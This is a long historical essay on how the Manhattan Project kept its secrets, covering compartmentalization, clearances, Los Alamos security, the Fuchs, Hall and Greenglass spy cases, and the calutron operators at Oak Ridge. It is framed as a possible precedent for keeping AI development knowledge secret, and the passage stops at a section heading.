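# How nuclear weapons secrecy was enforced on its workforce, and which parts could apply to AI

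## The secret and the number of people who had to keep it

The Manhattan Project, the United States Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost about $2 billion at the time. Security officers vetted the staff, kept groups of workers ignorant of each other's tasks, fenced off whole towns and asked newspapers to stay silent. The country had never before placed such controls on so many companies and universities. In 1946 Congress made many of them permanent in the Atomic Energy Act.

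Nuclear secrecy is an obvious precedent to consider when asking whether a government could keep other dangerous knowledge secret, including methods for building advanced AI. How good a precedent it is depends partly on whether the secrecy worked because few people knew the secret, and because the state owned or paid for the work. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates that the project made about 610,000 hires, mostly through private contractors. That is very different from the popular picture of a small group of physicists on government pay keeping quiet in the desert.

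### What there was to hide, and from whom

The biggest secret was that the project existed. An enemy who learned that the Americans were spending heavily on an atomic bomb would also learn that serious people thought one was possible, and might try harder to build one.

The secret also included the methods of making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which prevents an explosive chain reaction, and less than 1% uranium-235, which sustains one. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by the slight difference in the mass of their atoms. Wellerstein describes in *The Manhattan Project* how three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did this in sequence. Columns with one hot and one cold side raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, porous barriers raised it to 23%,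 and powerful magnets acting on streams of uranium ions raised it to an average of 84%. At Hanford, in Washington state, reactors turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and a chemical plant extracted about 225 grams of it from each ton of fuel. Oak Ridge and Hanford took roughly 80% of the project's labour and money.

A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon, using about 4% of the project's money. A uranium bomb could fire one piece of metal into another down a gun barrel, so that together they formed a critical mass, enough to sustain an uncontrolled chain reaction. Plutonium from the reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for this method and would have exploded early and weakly. The Los Alamos staff instead had to surround a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that squeezed it evenly to more than twice its density, a method called implosion. Design knowledge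 of this kind can be confined to a few people and documents. Oak Ridge had 45,000 construction workers at its peak, too many for officers to conceal the site itself, so they could hope to hide only its purpose.

The official account in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives three reasons for hiding the project from Germany and Japan: to keep them ignorant of Allied interest, to avoid spurring their own efforts, and to use the bomb with full surprise. Project leaders also correctly expected the Soviet Union to spy. They withheld information from their British partners too, who thought compartmentalization (dividing up knowledge within the project) looked like a convenient excuse.

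The project's leaders also hid it from Congress. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Germany probably could not stop the project by learning of it, whereas members of Congress could cut off its money or force a public debate. For the first years the Army paid for the project from funds that Congress had already voted for its engineers. This was no longer workable when the estimate for the 1945 fiscal year reached $600 million. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June he briefed four senators. Those seven then steered the appropriations past the other members. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, refused to go along. He had heard that scientists had sold the President on "breaking down the atom", and he threatened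 to air the rumours in public. Stimson won him over by promising a visit, and in May Engel and four other members toured Oak Ridge.

Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the project under its commander, General Leslie Groves, later spoke frankly about this use of secrecy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites Nichols's recollection of telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that such a command needed secrecy "to avoid interference" and could get that secrecy only in wartime.

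### Physicists censor themselves

Nuclear secrecy began before the Army was involved. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists saw at once that if each fission released enough neutrons to cause further fissions, a chain reaction would follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about those neutrons. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the plan that Szilard and his friends circulated in the spring of 1939. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate only among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

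The secrecy pact nearly worked. The leading British physicists agreed to it, as did several American groups and Niels Bohr, who doubted that it would do any good. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but his team also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep the pact, and if they held back while others published, they might lose the credit and the money that came with it. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments. One team's refusal was enough to defeat the pact, and refusing was quite rational for a team that expected others to break it.

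By 1940 there was a war in Europe and the mood had changed, though the American government still declined to act. That April, an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on the workings of a nuclear reactor. He then pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a good material for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, asked him to. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper predicting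 that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

These individual favours left gaps. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who had not made the connection to bombs published the first step towards making plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, closed the gap by persuading the editors of the scientific journals to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee of reviewers decided which to print and which to circulate privately. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report of 1945, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the start of June. According to Weart, Breit stopped all sensitive publication on fission in the United States within weeks of starting. He was able to do this because the papers all passed through a few editors and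 because he promised authors they would get credit later. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes three physicists still discussing by post in 1946 whether it was time to publish.

The lack of publications also revealed the secrecy. Quist notes that a Russian nuclear physicist looked through the American journals of 1940 and 1941, found hardly anything on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

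### The basic rules, and Roosevelt's order

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a group of civilian scientists led by Vannevar Bush. The committee was set up to do research for the armed services, and it took over the uranium work. It had to convince officers that academics could keep a secret, so it borrowed military rules. Four terms from those rules recur throughout the history of nuclear secrecy.

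Classification is an official decision to restrict a piece of information to authorised people. By November 1945 the Manhattan Project was sorting its information into four grades, from Top Secret down to Restricted. A security clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person receives only the classified information their job requires. Compartmentalization applies the same idea to a whole organisation. Managers divide the work so that each group knows only its own part.

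Quist shows that Bush's civilians adopted compartmentalization before the Army did, to win the armed services' trust, and that their secretary afterwards thought they had probably carried it too far. Scientists on the project later blamed the Army for the policy.

On 9 March 1942, Bush wrote to President Roosevelt that discussion of general policy on the bomb was still confined to five people: the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army chief of staff, the chemist James Conant and Bush himself (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Roosevelt replied two days later that he had no objection to handing the work to the War Department, provided Bush was certain of its arrangements for "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). His four-sentence note does not define the phrase. According to *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to interpret it as a mandate for unprecedented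 secrecy, under which even the existence of a secret project was secret. Groves told the Senate in 1946 that all his security measures followed Roosevelt's written instructions.

Under the Army, compartmentalization spread from laboratories to nearly everything else. Officers split up factory blueprints so that no one person could see much of the whole. They required some suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and had plant managers divide orders for raw materials among several firms. The National Counterintelligence Center also describes the monitoring of some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of other terms. Groves had feared that joining this voluntary scheme would do more harm than good. His fear was understandable, since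 thousands of journalists could learn from the request which subject was sensitive.

### Employed, cleared, informed

"Small workforce" can mean three different things here, and the numbers are far apart.

Employment is the easiest to count. Wellerstein uses an internal personnel volume from the Manhattan District, the Army's name for its organisation, that covers the period to the end of 1946. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. People usually quote that figure, but it leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet joined. Total hires came to about 610,000 (Wellerstein read the number off a chart) and departures to more than 560,000. Wellerstein estimates that the project had needed about 485,000 people up to August 1945. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* also gives a figure of well over 600,000. The number of separate individuals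 may be lower, because these are counts of hires and a carpenter who quit and signed on again would count twice.

The gap between the peak and the total comes from turnover. Among construction workers at Hanford, it averaged 20% a month, which implies a typical stay of about five months. Three workers resigned, because of illness, other jobs, or the conditions, for every one who was fired. Oak Ridge lost 17% of its construction workers a month. Even among the staff who ran the Oak Ridge plants, where stability was most desirable, turnover was 6.6% a month, and a little over 40% of those who left had been fired. A security system that depended on keeping its workers, or on keeping them content, would have failed within the first year.

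The number of these workers who held a clearance is much less certain, and the hiring figures do not help determine it. The Army routinely checked employees and looked harder at those whose record raised doubts or who had recently come from abroad. Wellerstein adds that Oak Ridge and Hanford turned away a huge number of applicants. In 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month from the military as a whole to check names against its files, which suggests that much of the wartime vetting was superficial.

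Having clearance did not mean knowing what the project was for. Practically none of the thousands at Oak Ridge had any real idea what they were producing. Most of the people who knew the purpose were at Los Alamos, and the rest were senior scientists at the university laboratories, some company managers and a few officials. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand staff for most of its life and just over 2,500 at the end of the war, so a fair guess is that a few thousand people knew in all, though nobody seems to have counted. Far fewer knew every side of the project. Groves testified in 1954 that he had kept even Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, from the full picture, because scientists with so much to interest them "would never do their own job".

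Even this rough count is uncertain, because staff broke the rules and outsiders worked out the secret. Szilard told senators in 1945 that men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know. Oppenheimer thought that by late 1944 every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was doing. Early in 1945, visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee, and told alarmed security officers that any technical person could have deduced the secret. Bush had foreseen this difficulty. In February 1942, he overruled the Navy when it refused the physicist Arthur Compton a clearance over some political petitions. He reasoned that someone who already understood fission was safer inside the project, under an oath and observation, than outside it. If a bomb was close, he thought, it might be well to bring in "practically every physicist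 in the country" with the relevant background.

### Why the number matters

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that no one's behaviour affects anyone else's. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people all stay silent with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p*, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is 0.1% (a purely illustrative figure), the secret has about a 90% chance of surviving the year when 100 people know it. That falls to 37% with 1,000 people and 8% with 2,500, roughly the number at Los Alamos at the end of the war. With 125,000 people, the chance is effectively zero, and we should expect about 125 leaks a year. Keeping the secret among 100 people for ten years is as risky as keeping it among 1,000 for one year. People who leave still count because they take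 what they know with them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* cites the project's own security history, in which officers reported more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. That is about one leak for every 400 hires. Most of the real leaks were careless talk, but the rate is only approximate because some reported cases began outside the workforce. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached on the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

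The project leaked steadily, yet the public did not learn of the bomb until one fell on Hiroshima. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that any one person can give away the whole secret, when most of the 125,000 knew only a fragment. Compartmentalization made *n* small for the most important secret, but left small leaks of everything else almost certain.

The assumption of independence fails too. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, several employees who were Communists or sympathisers passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice-consul. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, helped his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius obtain secrets for Soviet agents. People who leak because of a shared loyalty or a family tie leak together. If 1,000 people fall into 100 groups of ten, and each group either leaks or stays silent together,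 the chance of a year without a leak rises from 37% to 90%, but each leak carries the knowledge of ten people. Some influences also act on everyone at once. The project's security officers thought that their workers kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, which would keep *p* low across the whole workforce, but only while the war lasted.

A year with no known leaks does not prove that nobody has talked. The most damaging Soviet espionage of the war took place at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945, and the project's counterintelligence agents learned of it only in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended.

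## Los Alamos: open discussion inside a guarded laboratory

Most of the people who knew what the Manhattan Project was for worked at Los Alamos, and so did the spies who harmed it most. Groves wanted each scientist there to know only what his own task required. Oppenheimer wanted the scientists to talk freely among themselves, and in return he accepted tight controls on anything that passed between the laboratory and the outside world. They compromised. At least three men who worked under that arrangement, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

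### A civilian laboratory on an Army post

Before 1943 most American work on fission took place in universities. According to *Documents from Restricted Data*, the project's leaders feared that universities were too open to control, so they put the bomb laboratory on a remote mesa. Groves also intended to make it a military laboratory, with the scientists serving as uniformed officers. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* suggests that Oppenheimer did not much mind the idea.

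The physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly to military control. Robert Bacher and Hans Bethe had worked with Army officers on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and both thought the military too inflexible for the job. An anniversary history of the laboratory, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, quotes Oppenheimer's warning that "the solidarity of the physicists" was such that others who had already planned to come would reconsider. Good physicists were scarce by then and most had other war work, so Groves could not easily replace them.

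Groves backed down, though he reserved the right to militarize the laboratory later. He and James Conant set out the compromise in a letter and let Oppenheimer tell recruits that the laboratory would develop and make "an instrument of war". In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer recalled that putting on a uniform was "completely unwelcome" to the people he approached, and that nobody ever carried the compromise out. The scientists stayed civilians on what was otherwise an Army post. Although the government owned the site, paid for everything and was fighting a war, it still had to bargain with the few people who could do the work.

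### Who could read what, and who could listen

Oppenheimer was in charge of security inside the Technical Area, the fenced group of laboratories at the centre of the site. He set out his rules on 21 June 1943 in a memo called "Dissemination of Information". A person could read a secret document if it would help him work more effectively, or if it would help him keep the secret, since someone who does not know which facts are sensitive can give one away by accident. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information. Division leaders, one level up, could give any cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who had access to which secret documents. Oppenheimer made no rules for conversation and only urged people to think before they spoke.

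Groves's own rule, as the National Counterintelligence Center quotes it, was that a man should know everything his job required "and nothing else". Oppenheimer's rule differed from it less than the quarrel about them suggests, but the difference mattered in practice. Groves's rule allowed a chemist to see a document only if he needed it, while Oppenheimer's allowed him to see it if his scientific superiors judged that it would be useful to him.

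The sharpest dispute was over the colloquium, a meeting, soon held weekly, where scientists from all over the laboratory discussed its technical problems. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting only "staff members", meaning the scientists, and excluding technicians and other employees. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes the badges that distinguished these groups. Senior scientists and engineers, who generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, wore white badges that admitted them to Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress and problems. Managers told people with red and blue badges only what they needed to know.

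Groves conceded much less on what Los Alamos could learn from the rest of the project. He forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Arthur Compton's group designed the reactors. Los Alamos needed both to plan its work around how much uranium and plutonium would arrive, and when.

In the same month as the memo, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed in writing on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. Information could pass only if it would benefit the work at both places. The agreement ruled out sharing information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. It named the people at each site who could take part and required them to use an official report, a secret letter or a visit. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel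 to Chicago. Richard Tolman, the physicist who advised Groves, worried that the terms were too strict. Within weeks, so did Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, who was working part-time at Los Alamos.

By then Edward Condon, a senior physicist who had come from Westinghouse's research laboratories, had resigned over the policy. He left on 26 April 1943, after about a month. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, another of the anniversary histories, he believed the security arrangements would stop Los Alamos from coordinating with the other sites. He told Oppenheimer that working under them was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

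### Fences, letters and unlocked papers

Fences and guards made up most of the outer barrier. A woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high, with automatic alarms and two strands of barbed wire on top, ran round the Technical Area under 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the whole community. Military police guarded the three entrances to the inner area and the two to the outer one. Everyone on the site needed a security clearance and a pass, and wore a badge whose colour showed which areas they could enter. Outlying test sites kept lists of permitted visitors by name and badge number, and at two of them the Army built solid board fences to block the view from outside.

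From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and the Army told residents so. When Richard Feynman, a young theoretical physicist, sent his wife puzzles in code, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop. Officers also reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance telephone calls. At first residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. In the autumn of 1944 the Army began to allow trips nearby, though still not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and it posted plainclothes security men in the surrounding towns to enforce the limits. Scientists needed approval from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit another laboratory. The best-known scientists travelled under false names, Oppenheimer as James Oberhelm.

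Scientists inside the fence were careless about locking up their papers, and night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week. The Department of Energy describes most breaches at the laboratory as minor. Oppenheimer and his colleagues worried about the breaches chiefly because they might give the Army a reason to take over the laboratory's internal security.

In *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein points out that Groves's officers listened to calls and read letters throughout the war without finding any Soviet agents at Los Alamos. This was partly because Fuchs and Greenglass handed their papers to a courier in person, so the censors could not read them. Fuchs met his courier in Santa Fe, among other places.

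### How three spies got in, and how they were found

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had been active in Communist politics as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the British government knew by 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist, but it had no way to check the charge. The reports were also a poor reason to reject him, because they came from the secret police of the Nazi government he had fled.

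Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, was leading theoretical work on a British bomb at Birmingham and wanted Fuchs to help him. Officials first told Peierls that he could not tell Fuchs what the work was. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be no use to him unless he knew exactly what it was about (reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, the British domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs. He got his clearance anyway, with Peierls vouching for him. As soon as Fuchs learned the purpose of the work, he sought out a Soviet contact.

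Fuchs came to America in late 1943 with the British scientific mission to the Manhattan Project, and the Americans never investigated him. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had made the United States, Britain and Canada partners in atomic research, but it did not cover security clearances and left the agencies on each side to arrange them. Britain gave written assurances that its people were loyal, and the Manhattan District accepted them without asking about the evidence, on the grounds that the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. An American inquiry might not have found much, since Fuchs had spent most of his life in what was now an enemy country. But because American officials did not ask, they did not know about the Gestapo reports or MI5's doubts.

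Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method of enriching uranium used at Oak Ridge. He was one of three Britons who could see every part of that research. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, though he nearly did not go. James Chadwick, the head of the mission, wrote that July that he did not want Bethe to ask for Fuchs, whose special skill was in diffusion. In a commentary on the letter, Brian Cathcart notes that Fuchs was also reluctant to leave New York, so Moscow does not seem to have planned the move.

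At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division under Bethe, who said after Fuchs's arrest that he "knew everything we did". Fuchs could also read the documents on the hydrogen bomb, although he was not working on it. He gave the Soviet Union written, quantitative data on gaseous diffusion and on the atomic bomb. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, says the material Fuchs passed on included the key information on implosion and a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and important dimensions.

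Theodore Hall, an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. As a scientist, he was allowed to hear about the whole project, a right Oppenheimer had won for the laboratory's scientists. He supplied data on implosion and other parts of the design, which the Department of Energy calls an important supplement to Fuchs's material and a confirmation of it. Half a century later, Hall said he had wanted a balance of power. Wellerstein is a little suspicious of this late account and thinks the decision had a good deal to do with a clever teenager's confidence in his own judgement.

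David Greenglass was a machinist with no scientific training. He had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16, and the Army sent him to Los Alamos in August 1944 in a unit of technically skilled soldiers. He made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges in the implosion bomb. He did not know he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from Soviet agents in New York, who were using her to recruit him. By mid-1945 he had produced a crude sketch of the bomb and twelve pages of notes, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He also listed scientists at the laboratory and people there who might agree to spy.

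The first solid lead came after the war, when American analysts on the Venona project decoded parts of wartime Soviet cables. By 1949 they could tell that someone in the British mission had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944. MI5 soon narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, tapped both men's telephones and opened their letters. Fuchs confessed after a series of interviews, and on 1 March 1950 a British judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Fuchs described his courier to the FBI, which led to the arrest of Harry Gold in May. Gold had also collected papers from Greenglass, and he told the FBI everything he knew. Agents arrested Greenglass in June.

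The chain ended there because Hall had used a different courier. The decrypted cables also led the FBI to Hall, and by the 1950s its agents had a good idea of what he had done. But Gold had never dealt with Hall and could not testify against him, and the government never charged Hall. Soviet intelligence had compartmentalized its network, except that it let Gold serve both Fuchs and Greenglass, which is how the FBI got from Fuchs to Greenglass.

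Project investigators had known since 1945 that there had been spies at Los Alamos, but evidently not who they were. Early in 1947 Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in UN talks on atomic energy, reportedly told the Joint Committee that Soviet delegates were using phrases and asking questions that could only have come from secret information. Investigators took three more years to find Fuchs. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) notes that the public knew of only two Los Alamos spies until 1995, and identifies a fourth, Oscar Seborer. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Seborer was an Army technician who had already left for the Soviet Union when an informant named him to the FBI in 1955.

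Los Alamos had at least four spies in a workforce of just over 2,500, or roughly one in 600. Identifying those four took 74 years.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Estimates of how much later the test would have come without spies differ by a factor of ten.

Groves thought that Fuchs alone might have advanced the Soviet project by a year, and Oppenheimer said it could be as much as a year. The Joint Committee's staff estimated that four men had together advanced it by 18 months or more. These were Fuchs, Greenglass, and two physicists from the Anglo-Canadian project, Allan Nunn May, who had confessed, and Bruno Pontecorvo, whom the staff only suspected. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had visited Los Alamos during the war, was convinced that Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten.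 Decades later, the Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway's book gives an estimate of months or even years. A different and stronger claim appears in the laboratory's own magazine, where Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, writes that three spies "enabled the Soviet success", which implies that there might have been no success without them.

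The early figures were guesses about a programme that Americans could not see. The Joint Committee's staff reasoned by analogy that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further on. In particular, it would not have built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge to discover that gaseous diffusion was the best. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the Soviets used what they learned to skip the alternatives. Holloway, who later interviewed some of the Soviet scientists, disputes this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). He says the Soviet programme "pursued every path", as the American one had, because Stalin wanted a bomb as fast as possible.

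Holloway also gives reasons to doubt the longer estimates. Before Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet physicists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. He thinks people capable of that calculation could have built a bomb without help, though more slowly.

In August 1945 the Soviet Union also did not know where it would get its uranium, a problem that no spy at Los Alamos could solve. It found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany only in 1946. According to official figures, the Soviet programme had more than 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. That total is close to the number of hires on the Manhattan Project, but it counts people at work in one year, while the American figure counts everyone hired over several years.

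The shortage matters because a country can design a weapon and produce the material for it at the same time. If design takes *D* years and production takes *M*, the first bomb is ready after whichever is longer. Spies who cut *s* years from the design bring the bomb forward by

max(*D*, *M*) − max(*D* − *s*, *M*).

This is never more than *s*, and often less. If production takes four years and design would take five without help, spies who save two years of design work bring the bomb forward by only one, because the designers then have to wait for plutonium. Fuchs knew a great deal about production, but his special knowledge was of uranium-235, and the Soviets' first bomb was a plutonium weapon much like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A Soviet team searching Germany in 1945 came upon a hundred tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reckoned that it saved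 a year in building their first reactor, which is about what Groves estimated for Fuchs.

Stolen information is also useful only if the recipient believes it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Moscow did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. To an organisation that suspicious, a second source was more useful for confirming the first than for the new facts he supplied. Hall and Greenglass were probably valuable mostly for this reason.

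Even so, in May 1945, when the Soviets had been receiving material from Fuchs and others for years, Beria and Kurchatov were asking Stalin for only about 400 more people. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. So the spies seem to have told the Soviets how to build a bomb, and the bombing seems to have convinced Stalin to commit whatever resources it took. The evidence best fits a saving of one to two years from spying, and a saving of ten years is hard to believe.

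### Whether stricter rules would have stopped them

Fuchs is the hardest case for the view that Oppenheimer's openness was the mistake, because his job was the theory of the weapon and even a strict need-to-know rule would have given him access to it. Peierls had made the same point in Birmingham, when he refused to take on an assistant who could not know what he was calculating. Tighter rules could have kept Fuchs from the hydrogen bomb papers and some of his colleagues' work. They could also have kept him in New York. Groves had built a barrier between the enrichment plants and the bomb laboratory, but the project then moved Fuchs to the laboratory even though he knew one of the main enrichment processes in detail.

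For Hall, the answer depends on how much he learned from his own work and how much from colleagues, the library and the colloquium, which the public evidence does not settle. Without the colloquium, he would presumably have known less about the whole bomb, but he would still have known about the part he worked on.

Oppenheimer's restrictions already applied to Greenglass. As a technician he could not attend the colloquium, and his superiors had not told him what the moulds were for. By his own testimony he still learned far more than his duties required, so better discipline in the machine shop might have reduced what he could pass on. But his ignorance did limit the damage. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the curve of the explosive lenses, he could not supply it. When Gold later offered to visit him again while collecting papers from Fuchs, Gold's superior said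 it was not worth the trouble. The Joint Committee's staff ranked Greenglass the least useful of the four spies they studied.

Stricter rules would have hindered the work, though participants disagreed about how much. Groves thought compartments made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Leo Szilard told Congress that compartments between the laboratories had delayed the project by 18 months, because nobody put together the scattered facts showing that enough uranium-235 for bombs could be obtained. James Franck, who had worked in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Szilard's figure matches the Joint Committee's estimate of how much time spies had saved the Soviet Union, and is no better supported.

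Implosion depended on explosives, metallurgy and theory, so it needed discussion across specialities more than any other part of the design. Several of the people who made it work came from the British mission, which had nineteen members at Los Alamos. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Peierls took responsibility for implosion research, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses whose moulds Greenglass would later machine. The Army would have lost months at least if it had insisted on investigating all the mission's members itself, and excluding them would have kept out Tuck and Peierls as well as Fuchs. The Joint Committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Groves had decided early on that speed came before security, and by that standard admitting the British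 was worth the risk.

The Joint Committee's staff thought the better remedy was to investigate fewer people more closely. By their count, only a few hundred of some 200,000 participants knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping and vital information. Security officers could not concentrate on those few hundred because they also had to stop everyone else from revealing to Germany or Japan that the project existed. Closer investigation might well have caught Greenglass, an American who had joined a Communist organisation under his own name in New York. Investigators could have discovered that without a foreign government's help. Fuchs would have been harder to catch. MI5 put him under surveillance for several months in 1947, when he was back in Britain and still knew many of Los Alamos's secrets, but found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

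## Oak Ridge: a large workforce that was not told what it made

Greenglass could not give the Soviets the formula for the explosive lenses because nobody had told him. At Oak Ridge, the Army relied on the same kind of ignorance on a much larger scale. More than 22,000 people worked at Y-12, the plant that enriched uranium with magnets. Ray Smith, the plant's historian, thinks only about 100 of them, the chemists, would have known that the material was uranium. Even the chemists could not say "uranium". One of them, William Wilcox, told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that they called it "Tuballoy".

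### Eight hours with a needle

The separators at Y-12, called calutrons, gave uranium atoms an electric charge and shot them through a magnetic field, which bent their path into an arc. Uranium-235 is lighter, so it curved slightly more tightly than uranium-238, and receivers at the far end caught the two streams separately. The radius of the arc is proportional to √(*mV*), where *m* is the mass of the atom and *V* is the voltage that accelerates it. The two kinds of uranium differ in mass by about 1.3%, so the radii of their arcs differ by only about 0.6%. A 1.3% drop in the voltage would be enough to send uranium-238 along the path meant for uranium-235, so somebody had to watch every machine all the time.

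At Berkeley, where physicists had developed the calutron, everyone who had run one had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering. Oak Ridge had far more calutrons than people with those degrees, so the company running the plant hired young women, many of them just out of high school. Robert Livingston, who had come from Berkeley, called this "more or less an act of faith", according to Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

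Ruth Huddleston was one of the women. During her week of training, her employer told her not to discuss the work with family or friends, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*. All she needed to know was that she was helping to end the war. According to Y-12's *Bob Ellingson remembers*, Ellingson trained operators using terms that would help them remember each operation.

The National Archives' *The Calutron Girls* describes Huddleston spending eight-hour shifts at a large panel, adjusting handles, knobs and switches to keep a needle within a narrow range. The panel was a power supply for a separator elsewhere in the building. If something went wrong, operators called a supervisor instead of looking for the cause themselves.

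Nobody told her that the machine contained uranium, that it sorted atoms by weight, or that the product was for a bomb. Some operators were falsely told that they were making a kind of catalyst, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The National Counterintelligence Center confirms that officials made up a plausible but misleading account of the process for workers at this plant, and presented it as a secret shared only to help them do their jobs. Huddleston recalled hearing only that the work would help win the war.

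Gladys Owens, another operator, remembered that a man in a suit came to her class on the last day of training. He said he could teach them how to do the job but couldn't tell them what it was, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us". When she came back to Oak Ridge in 2004, she asked Smith to show her what she had been doing. He began to explain which part of the circuit her knobs had controlled, but she interrupted to say that she still didn't know, but that any hairpins she wore used to fly out and stick to the walls. So she had noticed the enormous magnets but had no theory that would connect them to a weapon.

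Some of the Berkeley scientists doubted that such operators could do the job, so the company held a contest between equal banks of machines, one run by the scientists and engineers and the other by the young women. By the plant's account, the women won easily. Explore Oak Ridge's *Who Were the Calutron Girls of Oak Ridge* gives the usual explanation that the scientists adjusted the dials too much, while the women touched them only when necessary. Ignorance may even have helped on this job, since operators who didn't understand the machine had no reason to experiment with it.

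### Posters, agents and blank cards

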